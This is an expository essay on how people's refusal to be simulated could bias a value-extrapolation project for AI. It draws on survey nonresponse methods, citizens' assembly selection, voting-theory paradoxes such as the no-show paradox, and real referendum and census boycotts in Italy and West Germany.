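The refusers themselves are the most direct source of information. The project could pick 100 of the 520 at random, try hard to persuade them, and let those 100 represent the whole group. About 54 of them would hold the value. If all 100 agreed, the estimate would be 0.48 × 25% + 0.52 × 54%, or 40%.

But holders are likely to be harder to persuade the second time too. If 20% of holders and 40% of other refusers change their minds, 37% of the new consenters hold the value and the estimate rises to 31%, which removes only 6 of the 15 points of bias. The method is exact only if refusers who change their minds resemble those who never do. In the Belgian follow-up to the European Social Survey, more than half of refusers refused again.

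The project could ask the refusers again for much less, such as an answer to one question with no simulation. More people would probably agree to that, but it would reveal only what they want now, before any extrapolation.

### Selection models and random payments

A selection model uses data on people who nearly refused to estimate the values of people who did refuse. Suppose everyone were lined up from most to least willing to consent. The model describes how the share who hold the value changes along the line. To observe part of this pattern, the project needs something that changes how many people consent without changing their values. A randomly assigned payment is a good candidate, because the people offered a large payment are otherwise like those offered none.

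Suppose 48% of people consent without payment, and 25% of those hold the value. A second random group is offered money; 60% of them consent, and 28.5% of those hold the value. Raising the consent rate by 12 points has raised the share of consenters who hold the value by 3.5 points. If the trend is linear, going from 60% to 100% consent would add about 11.7 points, so about 40% of the whole population would hold the value.

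Even if the straight line is correct, the estimate is very imprecise, because extending the line magnifies small random errors in the two observed shares. With a thousand people in each group, the margin of error is about 20 points either way. Reducing it to 2 points would require about 100,000 people in each group. The economist James Heckman's version of the model replaces the straight line with a curve based on the normal distribution. Both shapes are assumptions, because the data don't cover the least willing 40%.

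Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, could check such methods against the truth. In spring 2020 Statistics Norway, the national statistics agency, invited a random sample of adults to an online survey about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown. It randomly assigned them a chance, from 0% to 10%, of winning a prepaid card worth about $110 if they took part. Participation was 46% among those offered no prize and 52% among those with the best chances of winning. Norway's official records showed the jobs and earnings of everyone who had not taken part.

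The random prizes made it possible to test for bias without records. If refusal were unrelated to the answers, the groups should have given the same answers on average. But 7.5% of participants who were offered nothing had applied for unemployment benefit, compared with 10.4% of those with the best chances of a prize, so refusal was distorting at least one group's result.

Correcting the distortion was much harder. These are the estimates of how many Norwegians had a job before the lockdown:

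| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Official records | 57% |
| Participants, uncorrected | 65% |
| Bounds with no assumptions | 30% to 83% |
| Bounds using the random prizes | 34% to 83% |
| Selection model with a straight line | 77% |
| Heckman's selection model | 83% |

Both selection models moved the estimate in the wrong direction. A milder assumption, that non-participants differ from participants in the direction the prizes suggested, gave bounds that excluded the true value for all six outcomes Dutz and colleagues examined. Weighting by age, sex, schooling and immigration status also helped little. Among people offered the best chances of a prize, weighting raised the error in the estimated share who had lost their jobs from about 2 percentage points to nearly 5.

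The researchers' explanation is that two kinds of people were missing. Prizes brought in people who had seen the invitation but thought the reward too small, and they tended to have jobs. Reminder emails brought in people who had never seen the invitation, and they tended not to have jobs. A model based only on the prizes estimated that the missing people were even more likely to be employed than the participants, when overall they were less likely.

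Dutz and colleagues then built a model that used both prizes and reminders. It needs more assumptions, including that 40% of people never saw an invitation, a figure they chose after consulting survey staff at the agency. One version produced bounds that contained the truth for five of the six outcomes. A stricter version put the share of people with large earnings losses at 16.5%, which was almost exactly right, but it put average monthly earnings before the lockdown above $4,100. The true average was $3,096, so this estimate was worse than the uncorrected one of $3,795. The new model is clearly better than the old ones, but its designers had seen how those failed on this same survey, so it still needs a test on fresh data.

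Two of its assumptions look weaker for values than for jobs. The model assumes that people's answers don't change between the first invitation and the last reminder, which the researchers consider less plausible for attitudes. And offering payment doesn't help measure the values of people who would refuse at any price. If everyone who thinks that no AI should govern human beings refuses for that reason, the random groups' answers to that question will match, and the test will find no bias however wrong the result is.

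The political scientist Michael Bailey has applied the same idea to election polls. In *Randomized Response Instruments* (2024), Bailey explains that pollsters can use any random change in how they approach people, provided that it affects whether people respond but not what they say. In *Nonignorable Nonresponse in Political Surveys* (2024), he uses a 2019 survey to argue that refusal may have hidden some of Trump's support in the Midwest and among Democrats while exaggerating it among Republicans. The Midwestern finding fits the errors of the 2020 polls, though the chapter appeared after those errors were known. If Bailey is right that the bias ran in opposite directions in different groups, a single national correction would have made the estimates for some groups less accurate.

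### What citizens' assemblies do about it

Organizers of citizens' assemblies already deal with heavy refusal. An assembly is a panel of ordinary people who discuss a public question and make recommendations. Organizers invite thousands of people at random, of whom usually only 2% to 5% volunteer, and then choose the panel from the volunteers by a second lottery.

*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) presents a second lottery that makes up for unequal volunteering. The researchers tested it on Climate Assembly UK, which invited about 60,000 people and drew 1,715 volunteers for 110 seats. The organizers knew nothing about the people who hadn't replied, so the researchers compared the volunteers with 1,915 people from a general survey of the British public. If graduates are twice as common among volunteers as in the population,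 they must volunteer at twice the average rate.

To combine several characteristics, they assume that each one gives people an independent chance of dropping out. A person's probability of volunteering is then

q = β₀ × β₁ × β₂ × …

where β₀ covers reasons unrelated to any known characteristic, and each other β covers one characteristic, such as age group or region. The second lottery picks volunteers in proportion to 1/q. By the researchers' estimates, the least likely volunteers had a q of 0.78%, which would give them about a 23% chance of a seat, while someone with the average q of 2.9% would have about a 6% chance. Multiplying each chance by q gives about 0.18% in both cases, so everyone who gets an invitation has the same overall chance of a seat.

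This is another form of weighting, with the same weakness. The lottery brought every group defined by age, education and the other known characteristics to within one expected seat of its fair share. But Flanigan and colleagues left views on climate change out of their main analysis, because only four volunteers were "not at all concerned" about it and that group's fair share was 6.5 seats. These figures imply that roughly one in 900 such people volunteered, compared with one in 35 overall. Seating all four would still have left the group short, and they may have been unusual, since they were willing to spend time discussing a problem that didn't worry them. The method's guarantees also don't cover people who would never volunteer.

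Many organizers now use a later algorithm from an overlapping team, which had selected more than 40 panels by June 2021. Organizers set quotas for characteristics such as age and education, and the algorithm makes the volunteers' chances as equal as the quotas allow, starting with whoever has the lowest chance (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021, *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*). It doesn't estimate who volunteers. On one panel with 1,727 volunteers, it raised the lowest chance of a seat from at most 0.03% to 2.6%. This is much fairer to volunteers, but it does no more than the quotas already do for people who stayed away.

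*City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) points out that a survey, unlike an assembly, can count one resident several times. A simulation project could do the same and give the four unconcerned volunteers the weight of six or seven people, or of a thousand, but it would still have only four people's reasons to work with.

### Checking a correction when nobody can see the answer

Researchers discovered that the Norwegian corrections had failed by comparing them with official records, which contained the right answers. But no records show what refusers would want after learning more and reflecting for years.

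Bounds are least affected by this problem, because they need no assumptions about refusers that would need checking. But they require accurate simulations of the consenters, and they leave out any influence simulated people would have on one another under coherent extrapolated volition.

The random-payment test also still works. If randomly chosen groups offered different payments end up with different average extrapolated values, that proves refusal is distorting the result, without any outside record. Similar averages would be much weaker evidence that there is no distortion.

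After weighting, a project could confirm that its consenters match the census on age or the last election on votes, but neither match would show whether their extrapolated values match the population's. It could also check how accurately known characteristics predict those values among consenters. They might predict poorly, because reflection could weaken the link between people's backgrounds and what they want. The project can't check selection models or the choice of φ at all for people who never consent. Estimating particular refusers' values from what others know about them may also override the refusal that the project set out to respect.

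The project could partly test a method for estimating refusers' values by treating some consenters as if they had refused. It could set aside everyone who agreed only after several requests or a large payment, estimate their extrapolated values from the remaining consenters, and compare the estimates with their actual simulations. A method that failed this test would not deserve trust, but one that passed might still fail on people who never agree, as happened with the Norwegian selection models when a trend among participants was applied to people who had never opened the invitation.

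## When could people gain by refusing?

Whether someone gains by refusing depends on how the project handles refusals. If it takes a simple average of accurate simulations, anyone who refuses moves the result away from what they want. Refusing can help them if the project weights groups, fills refusers' places with a default value, or requires a minimum number of participants. One person's refusal would usually change almost nothing, so the practical risk comes from organized blocs.

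### Does accurate simulation leave refusal as the only lever?

People who answer a survey or vote can lie about what they want. Suppose four people are deciding how much an AI may do without asking anyone, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Their ideal values are 0.6, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.2, and the project uses the average, 0.5. If the person who wants 0.6 claims to want 1.0, the average rises to 0.6, which is what they wanted. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024) describes this temptation to exaggerate as a well-known weakness of averaging.

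If the simulation were accurate, people couldn't gain by lying about their values, because the project would read those values from the models instead of asking. Refusing or agreeing to take part would then be one of the main ways left to influence the result.

Voting theorists call a rule strategyproof if no one can gain by lying, and say that it satisfies participation if no one can gain by staying away. *Settling the Score* (Elkind, Greger and colleagues, 2023) compares eight rules for dividing a budget among several purposes. Only two are strategyproof, but seven satisfy participation, including the simple average. A project with accurate simulations could therefore use the average without worrying about lies or strategic refusal.

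That would be an advantage, because strategyproof rules have drawbacks of their own. Under one such rule, independent markets, lying never helps, and *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) proves that taking part honestly never hurts. But suppose two people both want to spend 80% of a budget on medicine and disagree about the other 20%. Elkind and colleagues show that independent markets can give medicine only 60%, while averaging their proposals gives it 80%.

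The argument that simulation prevents lying has some gaps. Researchers build today's simulations from interviews and questionnaires, and people can lie in those. Someone might also try to change their own values before the project models them.

A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as a gain. Proofs about participation assume that people judge the result by the same values the project records. Suppose a woman wants 0.9 today but would want 0.1 after long reflection, and the other participants' extrapolated values average 0.5. Joining would lower the average, so by her present values she does better to refuse, even under a simple average. People who expect reflection to change them in ways they now reject could have a reason to refuse under almost any rule.

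People could also gain by refusing if their simulations are inaccurate. Suppose a man holds some value, and a share M of the other simulated people appear to hold it too. If his simulation gets his view right with probability q, joining raises the expected share only when q is greater than M. If 70% appear to agree with him and his simulation is 60% likely to be right, he would do better to stay out. So people whom the models imitate badly have an extra reason to refuse, at least on questions where they are in the majority.

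### Simple averages

Suppose the simulations are accurate and people judge the result by their extrapolated values. If N people take part and their average is M, and someone with value v then leaves, the new average is

(N × M − v) / (N − 1) = M + (M − v) / (N − 1)

When a person who wants v leaves a group of N people whose average is M, the result moves by (M − v) / (N − 1), always away from v. If the person who wants 0.6 leaves the group of four, the average falls from 0.5 to 0.47. The gap between the result and what the person wanted grows by a factor of N / (N − 1), here from 0.10 to 0.13. When a project averages many values at once, every gap grows by this factor, so a person who leaves can't gain on one question by giving up another.

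The median, or middle value, is also safe on a single question, because leaving either moves it away from the leaver or does nothing. But it is the one rule of the eight that fails to satisfy participation when people divide a budget. The medians for the different purposes may not add up to 100%, so the project has to rescale them. Here is an example with five people:

| Person | Medicine | Science | Art |
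|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Ben | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Cara | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Dev | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Eve | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The medians are 40%, 40% and 0%, which the project rescales to 50%, 50% and 0%. If Ana refuses, the medians become 30%, 40% and 0%, which rescale to about 43%, 57% and 0%. That is much closer to the 40–60 split Ana wanted.

### Weighting by group

Weighting can reduce refusal bias, but it also gives some people a reason to refuse. Suppose the four people belong to two groups that count equally. In group one, one person wants 0.6 and the other wants 1.0, so the group's average is 0.8. Both members of group two want 0.2, so the result is 0.5. If the person who wants 0.6 refuses, group one's average becomes 1.0 and the result rises to 0.6, which is what that person wants. Under the simple average, the same refusal would lower the result to 0.47.

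The refusal works because the person's influence passes to the other member of the group, who wants the same kind of change but more of it. In general, if a group counts for a share w of the result and has n consenters whose average is g, one person's departure moves the result by

w × (g − v) / (n − 1)

Refusing helps people whose values lie between the overall result and their own group's average, as long as the result doesn't move too far past their values. People more extreme than their group only lose by refusing. On a yes-or-no question everyone's value is 0 or 1, so no single person can gain this way. The incentive exists only where people want different amounts of something.

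The example also works with larger numbers. If group one had 500 people at 0.6 and 500 at 1.0, and everyone at 0.6 refused, the result would again be 0.6. The group would appear to want 1.0 unanimously. This refusal would be non-ignorable, which is the one kind that weighting can't correct, so weighting can encourage refusals that it can't fix.

A similar problem arises if the project gives each missing person's weight to the consenter whose views are closest. *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (Cohensius, Manor and colleagues, 2016) studies a model of this in which people can choose whether to take part but can't misreport their views. A vote that changes the result always helps the person who casts it if no weight is transferred, but with the transfer, a new participant also changes other people's weights and can end up worse off by joining.

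For example, suppose 40% of a large population want 0 and 60% want 0.55, but only two people take part, one at 0 and one at 1. The people at 0.55 are slightly closer to 1, so they are counted as wanting 1 and the result is 0.6. If a third person, who wants 0.6, joins, everyone at 0.55 is counted as wanting 0.6 instead, and the result drops to 0.36. The newcomer would have got exactly what they wanted by refusing, but joining brings the result much closer to the true average of 0.33.

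Such transfers may still be a good idea. Cohensius and colleagues prove that passing on missing people's weight never increases the error when the outcome is the median of views along a line. They find that this also holds when people choose strategically whether to take part.

### Default values

A project could instead keep a place for every refuser and fill it with a fixed default value, d. If one of N people refuses, and that person's own value is v, the result moves by (d − v) / N. The refuser gains when d lies further from the result than v does, in the same direction, again provided that the result doesn't overshoot v by too much.

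Suppose 60 people want the AI to have 0.6 of full freedom and 40 want 0.3. If all take part, the average is 0.48. A cautious project might set the default for people who refuse to 0, meaning that the AI must always ask. If the 40 all refuse, the result falls to 0.36, much closer to their 0.3. With a default of 0.5, the same refusal would raise the result to 0.56, further from what they want.

If the project counts every refuser as a "no" on a yes-or-no question, opponents neither gain nor lose on that question by refusing, while supporters who refuse hurt their own side. But a single default would have to cover thousands of questions, and "no" isn't always the cautious answer. Which answer is cautious depends on whether the project asks if the AI should extend lives or if it should leave them as they are.

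### Participation quorums

A project worried about refusal bias might promise to act only if enough people take part. This promise can make refusal more effective than opposition.

Suppose a plan needs a majority of votes cast and a quorum of 50%. Out of a hundred people, 45 are for it, 30 are against it and 25 are absent for unrelated reasons. Participation is 75%, so the plan passes by 45 to 30. If the opponents stay away too, only 45% take part and the plan fails, as if the 25 absent people had also opposed it. Opponents can block a plan this way whenever its supporters can't reach the quorum by themselves.

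The tactic is risky. If supporters persuade five of the 25 absent people to join them, the quorum is met and the plan passes by 50 to 0. The risk is greater in a simulation project than in a referendum because consenting once gives a person influence over every question. If the quorum was met anyway, someone who refused to take part to stop life extension would also lose their say on privacy, animals and everything else. A boycott therefore makes most sense for people who want to stop the whole project.

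A small change to the rule removes the incentive. The project could require that supporters make up, say, 40% of everyone it asked, instead of requiring that half of everyone take part. The 45 supporters would then be enough whether or not their opponents took part. The project would still need a majority rule to protect the opponents who do take part.

A coherence threshold measured only among consenters has the opposite effect to a quorum, because opponents who refuse help the plan through.

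### The no-show paradox

If the AI has to choose one of several whole plans, the project might ask the simulated people to rank them. Under some ways of counting rankings, people can get an outcome they like better by refusing to take part. Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams described this in 1983 and called it the no-show paradox.

In a later survey of voting methods, Brams and Fishburn give an example with 93 people and three options. If no option has a majority of first choices, the top two go to a runoff:

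| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | A | B | C |
| 24 | B | C | A |
| 46 | C | A | B |

A has the fewest first choices and drops out. Its 23 supporters prefer B to C, so B wins the runoff by 47 to 46. If two more people join who rank the options A, B, C, then A has 25 first choices and B has 24, so B drops out instead. B's supporters move to C, which beats A by 70 to 25. By joining, the two newcomers change the winner from their second choice to their last.

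The same thing happened in Alaska's special election for the US House of Representatives in August 2022. Alaska uses ranked-choice voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes and transfers those votes to each voter's next choice until someone has a majority. Nick Begich, a Republican, went out first, and Mary Peltola, a Democrat, then beat Sarah Palin, another Republican, by 91,266 votes to 86,026. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022) shows that if 6,000 people who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last had stayed at home, Palin would have gone out first and Begich would have beaten Peltola.

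This was the first documented no-show paradox in an American ranked-choice election. *Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland* (2023) reports others but describes them as rare.

Such cases may be less rare when there are more options. Mohsin (2026), in *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences*, generated artificial electorates in which views lay along a single line, such as from left to right. With nine options, as many as 95% of these electorates contained a group that could have gained by staying away from a ranked-choice vote. That figure includes cases in which the group's members could not have known this. Real electorates are also less tidy than artificial ones, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people would try it.

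### Moulin's theorem

Many voting theorists think that if one option would beat each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote, it should win. This option is called the Condorcet winner, and in Alaska it was Begich, who would have beaten both Peltola and Palin. Switching to a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one would still let people sometimes gain by staying away. In 1988 the economist Hervé Moulin proved this for every such rule that picks a single winner, provided there are at least four options and enough voters. His proof needed 25 voters.

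Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, lowered the required number of voters to 12 using a computer program that checks large sets of logical conditions. The program also found a rule for four options that works with up to 11 voters, so the number can't go lower. The rule is a table of about 1.2 million cases.

One of their proofs is short enough to follow by hand. In a version for rules that pick a single winner, it starts with ten people:

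| People | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, D, C |
| 2 | D, C, A, B |
| 3 | B, D, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B, D |

Suppose the rule chooses A or B, and that no one can ever gain by staying away. (If the rule chooses C or D, the same argument works with A and D swapped and B and C swapped.)

1. Two people join who rank the options A, B, C, D. The winner must still be A or B, or they would have done better to stay away.
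2. If the winner is A, three people join who rank the options A, C, B, D. A must still win, because it is their first choice. But C now beats each of the others by 8 to 7, so the rule has to choose C.
3. If the winner is B, five people join who rank the options B, A, C, D. B must still win for the same reason. But A now beats B and C by 9 to 8 and D by 12 to 5, so the rule has to choose A.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so under any such rule someone could sometimes gain by staying away. This version of the proof needs 17 people. The proof for 12 is longer because it also considers people leaving. Brandt and colleagues show that choosing the winner by lottery doesn't remove the impossibility, which again begins at 12 people.

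One of several ways around the theorem is to have only three options. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) notes that Moulin found a rule that meets both conditions in this case. The rule chooses the option whose worst head-to-head result is least bad, and breaks ties in a fixed order.

The problem also disappears when views lie along a single line, because a Condorcet winner then always exists, apart from ties. Mohsin's proof for a closely related case is that if A wins and people who prefer B to A leave, A's lead over B grows, so B can't become the winner. Views on how much freedom to give an AI might lie along a single line, but views on which whole future is best probably wouldn't.

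Another solution is to drop the requirement that the Condorcet winner always win. Under the Borda count, which gives each option points for its position in every ranking, no group can gain by abstaining.

A project might settle for a weaker guarantee, that adding a person who ranks the winning option first can never make it lose. But Holliday (2026) proves in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement* that no rule can combine this guarantee with three other reasonable requirements. The rule must choose the option that would win every head-to-head vote (the Condorcet winner) if there is one, must never choose an option that would lose every head-to-head vote, and must allow one more voter to break any tie in favour of any of the tied options. Existing rules can satisfy any three of the four conditions, so a project would have to decide which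 one to give up.

An AI might also serve several aims instead of one plan. *Participation Incentives in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (2023) studies elections in which people approve as many candidates as they like and several win. No group can gain by abstaining under rules that score each possible set of winners by how many of them each voter approves. The Method of Equal Shares, which is designed to represent groups in proportion to their size, lacks this guarantee, and under it even someone who approves of none of the winners can sometimes do better by abstaining.

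### Threatening to refuse

People might also gain by threatening to refuse, if the project gives in to the threat. The 30 opponents in the quorum example could offer to take part only if the project drops the plan. Their threat is credible because refusing would also stop the plan. If the plan had 55 supporters, the opponents would gain nothing by refusing, so the project could ignore the threat.

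A bloc can prevent a quorum by refusing if it is larger than the margin by which participation would otherwise exceed the quorum. If 75% of people are expected to participate and the quorum is 50%, 26 people in a hundred would have to refuse. If the quorum is 70%, only six would. A high quorum limits how biased the result can be, but it also gives small groups a veto, and several groups could each demand different things in return for participating.

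Under a simple average, people who refuse give up their own influence, so a threat to refuse is weaker. The threat could still work if the project needs public support, because a large bloc that announced a boycott could damage the project's reputation, even though the boycott would move the average away from the bloc's own values.

Arbital also tries to keep strategy out of the extrapolation. Its plan lets the project's contributors approve or reject the outcome, and the AI would remove any worry about that check from its models of people so that the check couldn't influence what they want. The AI couldn't do the same for consent, because real people make that decision and can make it strategically.

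The best defence is probably to choose a rule under which nobody gains by refusing, and to commit to it before anyone makes a threat. The project could also fix the list of participants before publishing any results. Otherwise people who have the right to withdraw could look at the first result, work out whether leaving would improve it for them, and leave if so.

### One person among billions

If eight billion people took part and someone's value differed from the average by 0.5, their refusal would move the result by less than a ten-billionth. Hardly anyone would refuse for so small an effect. Any reluctance to have their mind copied, or curiosity about the project, would influence their decision far more.

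One person would count for more in a smaller project. In a simple average of a thousand simulated people, each supplies 0.1% of the result. If a group makes up 10% of the population but has only 20 consenters, weighting by population share gives each of them 0.5%. So the incentive to refuse strategically is strongest in the groups with the fewest consenters.

Apathy could distort the result more than strategy does. Cohensius and colleagues consider people who stay away whenever their own vote wouldn't change the result. If the project takes the median and settles ties in favour of the lower value, the only stable outcome is for the person with the lowest value to take part alone. This is an extreme case, since many people vote even though they know their vote is unlikely to matter, but it doesn't require anyone to want to manipulate the result.

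### What a bloc would need

A bloc can have a large effect, but only if it is the right size. In the Alaska election, 34,049 people ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last. Based on the vote totals Graham-Squire and McCune give, at least 5,164 of them would have had to stay home for Begich to survive the first round. If more than 8,407 had stayed home, Begich would no longer have beaten Peltola. Between 15% and 25% of the group would therefore have had to abstain while the rest voted as usual, and no one knew these numbers until after the count.

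People sometimes need only rough knowledge to gain by refusing. In Mohsin's artificial electorates, five options were arranged in a line. When three people who preferred the second option and then the first abstained, they got a better result in 14% of cases and a worse one in only 1%. But when the three came from one end of the line and ranked the options in order, abstaining helped them in 7% of cases and hurt them in 10%.

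Extrapolation makes the calculation much harder. Members of a bloc would have to predict what everyone, including themselves, would want after years of reflection. Someone at 0.6 today who refuses in order to raise the result might have wanted 0.3 after reflection. A quorum boycott is an exception, because its organizers only need to predict how many people will take part.

Members also have a reason to consent secretly. If the boycott succeeds, they have lost nothing, unless enough others also consented to meet the quorum, and if it fails, they still have a say in the value target. Organizers would find it hard to prevent this if the project kept its list of participants private. A group with strong shared principles might keep to the boycott anyway, and such groups may also contain many people who would refuse even without a strategic reason.

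### Other ways to change the extrapolation base

A simple average best discourages strategic refusal, since your own refusal hurts you, but you still gain if someone who disagrees with you refuses. In the opening case, 70% of the 600 consenters favoured life extension. If the coherence threshold had been 75%, supporters could have reached it by frightening 40 of the 180 consenting opponents into refusing, perhaps just by spreading rumours about what happens to simulated minds.

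People could also recruit allies who would not otherwise take part. If parents decide for their children, members of a movement could increase its share by having more children or by consenting for the ones they have. If the project includes everyone alive on a certain day, powerful people could try to choose the day, or even influence who lives that long. If the project weights groups, people could argue over the boundaries, since a group of moderates has less influence when it is counted as part of a larger group with strong views.

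A project has to balance these incentives against refusal bias when it chooses a rule. The table assumes that the simulations are accurate and that people judge the result by their extrapolated values:

| Rule | Effect on refusal bias | Who could gain by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of consenters | Leaves it uncorrected | No single person |
| Weighting by group | Removes the part that known characteristics explain | People between the overall result and their own group's average |
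| Giving missing people's weight to the nearest consenter | Often reduces it | Some people whose presence would take weight from a useful ally |
| Default value for each refuser | Replaces it with a pull towards the default | People between the result and the default |
| Coherence threshold among consenters | Can create false agreement or hide real agreement | Not opponents, whose refusal helps the plan |
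| Minimum share of supporters among everyone asked | Favours inaction | No one, though opponents lose nothing on that question |
| Participation quorum | Limits it, but leaves the rest uncorrected | Opponents, if supporters can't meet the quorum alone |
| Ranked-choice elimination | Leaves it uncorrected | Some groups, when their absence changes who is eliminated |
| Rules that always choose a Condorcet winner | Leave it uncorrected | Some people, when there are four or more options and views don't lie along a line |

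## Has organized refusal changed outcomes in practice?

Organized refusal has changed outcomes mainly where a rule made the result depend on how many people took part. In Italy, people who stayed at home have helped defeat referendums that most of those who voted supported. Census boycotts have usually had less effect on the figures, because officials could fill gaps from other records. However, a threatened boycott in West Germany was part of a campaign that won stronger privacy rights. Withholding data from AI systems has so far had little measurable effect except in specialized fields.

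### Italy's referendum boycotts

Italians can repeal a law by referendum, but the result is valid only if more than half of eligible voters take part. In June 2025 they voted on five questions. Four concerned worker protections, and the fifth would have let immigrants from outside the European Union apply for citizenship after five years instead of ten. Unions and centre-left parties campaigned for Yes. Shelton (2025) reports in *Italy* that Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni went to a polling station to declare she would not vote and encouraged her supporters to stay away. Only about 30% of voters took part, so all five proposals failed.

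On reinstating unfairly dismissed workers, 88% of valid votes were Yes. Out of every hundred eligible people, about 26 voted Yes, 4 voted No and 70 stayed home. If just over 20 of the absent people had voted No, turnout would have reached the quorum and Yes would have won by about 26 to 24. Those 20 opponents therefore did more for their side by staying away than they could have by voting. On citizenship, only 65% of voters chose Yes, so the same 20 people could have defeated the proposal by voting No, by about 30 to 20.

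*Referendum 2025*, from the Italian research institute Istituto Cattaneo (2025), estimates who did not vote by comparing the results at each polling station with those of the 2024 European election. In eight of ten large cities, more than 80% of people who had voted for Meloni's party in 2024 did not vote on the dismissals question. Almost everyone who had voted for the main left-wing parties voted on it. The exact percentages are uncertain because the method assumes that a party's supporters behave similarly in every part of a city, but the difference is far too large for that assumption to explain.

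Some people who stayed at home were not boycotting the vote. Most supporters of the small liberal parties also abstained, even though those parties favoured easier citizenship. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The results of the abrogative referendum on labor and citizenship* lists lack of interest in the questions, and in referendums generally, among the likely reasons. Istituto Cattaneo thinks that polls and past turnout had already shown that the quorum was out of reach. Meloni's call may therefore have made little difference to the result, though earlier boycotts had partly caused the low turnout in past referendums.

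The 1999 referendum on Italy's electoral system is a better example of how few people a boycott can need. About 91% of voters supported the change, but it failed because turnout was 49.6%, just below the 50% quorum. Many people on the electoral roll lived abroad and did not vote. According to Istituto Cattaneo, the result showed that a little strategic abstention, added to ordinary abstention, could block a referendum. Two of the ten rounds of referendums before 1999 missed the quorum, compared with seven of the eight since then.

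In March 2026 Italians voted on a judicial reform. This time no minimum turnout was required, because the reform changed the constitution. Turnout was 59%, and No won with 54% of the vote, according to *Il consumo di informazione politico-elettorale durante la campagna referendaria 2026* (2026), a report by AGCOM, the Italian communications regulator. Istituto Cattaneo's *Il referendum sulla magistratura* (2026) estimates that only about 13% of people who voted for the centre-right in 2022 abstained.

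Comparing the two referendums doesn't isolate the effect of the quorum, because Meloni's government supported the 2026 reform and so wanted its voters to turn out, and because the two analyses compare turnout with different earlier elections. But centre-right voters who stayed home in 2026 hurt their own side. Istituto Cattaneo calculates that if they had turned out at the same rate as centre-left voters, Yes would have gained about 4 percentage points, making the result roughly even.

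After the 2025 boycott, the two sides also disagreed about what the result meant. Giovanbattista Fazzolari, an ally of Meloni in the government, said it had strengthened the government and weakened the opposition. The sponsors of an Italian Senate bill to change the constitution called the celebrations disrespectful to the 15 million people who had voted, 12 million of them for Yes. Neither side could say how the 70% who didn't vote would have voted. Similarly, if a simulation project failed to reach a quorum, its organizers wouldn't know from that result whether people had opposed the plan, distrusted the project or ignored the invitation.

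### Do quorums cause boycotts?

Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010), in *Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout*, examined every referendum held between 1970 and 2007 in the countries that then belonged to the European Union. They found that participation quorums raised abstention by more than ten percentage points. Countries with quorums may differ from others in ways the study could not fully control for. However, *Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts*, a laboratory study, also found that quorums lowered participation, and that they made complete boycotts much more likely.

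The experiment also tested approval quorums, which require a minimum number of votes in favour instead of a minimum turnout. These had similar effects. A simulation project that replaced its participation quorum with a minimum share of supporters might therefore still lack opponents' views on every other question.

A boycott doesn't always require a campaign to persuade people to refuse. Herrera and Mattozzi (2010), in *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda*, model two parties that spend money to get their supporters to vote. Once there is a quorum, the party that opposes change can save its money and hope that too few people turn up. In one example, the two parties expect equal support and the effects are:

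| Quorum | Expected turnout | Chance that the reform passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | 35% | 43% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |

With a 40% quorum, expected turnout falls below 40%, although it would have been above 40% without the quorum. With a 25% quorum, the reform is more likely to pass than with no quorum, because its supporters campaign harder while its opponents do nothing. So a rule that encourages opponents to stay away can help the other side. The last row is unrealistic, since it assumes that nobody votes unless a party persuades them to.

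Local votes on property taxes in Oregon give some idea of how often absence decides the result. From 1997, these votes required a turnout of at least 50%. Herrera and Mattozzi cite a count of 1,117 proposals, of which 141 failed because of the quorum. About half of those, or roughly 6% of all the proposals, would have passed if just enough extra people had turned up to meet the quorum, even if they had all voted No. Low turnout therefore defeated roughly 70 proposals that those extra No votes would not have defeated. The count doesn't show how many of the absent people stayed home to block a proposal.

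Boycotts can also put pressure on people who want to take part. If most opponents stay at home, anyone seen at a polling station is probably a supporter, even though their ballot is secret. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010), in *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes*, warn that this allows undemocratic pressure. A simulation project could reduce the problem by keeping its list of participants private.

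### West Germany's census boycotts

The West Germans who refused to take part in the censuses of the 1980s objected to being counted, or at least to what the government might do with their answers. They resemble people who would refuse simulation on principle more closely than nonvoters in a referendum do, since nonvoters rarely object to voting itself.

The West German government planned a compulsory census for spring 1983. The historian Larry Frohman writes that its questions were less intrusive than those of the 1970 census, and that even opponents found them more banal than dangerous. Opponents objected mostly to the rules for using the data. Local officials could check people's answers against the population register, and ministries could obtain individual records without names, which computers might be able to match to people. Munich offered census takers a bonus for each unregistered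 resident they found, and doubled it for foreigners. Many protesters also remembered how the Nazis had used information about the population.

By early March, a coordinating office in Hamburg knew of 400 groups planning to boycott the census. The boycott did not go ahead as planned, because the Federal Constitutional Court suspended the census in April while it considered complaints from citizens. In December the court ruled that the government could hold a census, but could not compare the answers with the register or share them as freely as it had planned. The court also recognized a right to "informational self-determination", meaning that people should have a say in how others use their personal information.

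This was a major success for the opponents, and it forced the government to rewrite other laws too. It is unclear how much the boycott contributed. The people who sued won the ruling, while the boycott groups showed how widespread the concern was. Together they changed the terms of the census before anyone could find out whether refusal would have distorted its results. Similarly, many people who refuse to be simulated might accept a different promise about who can use the model of their mind.

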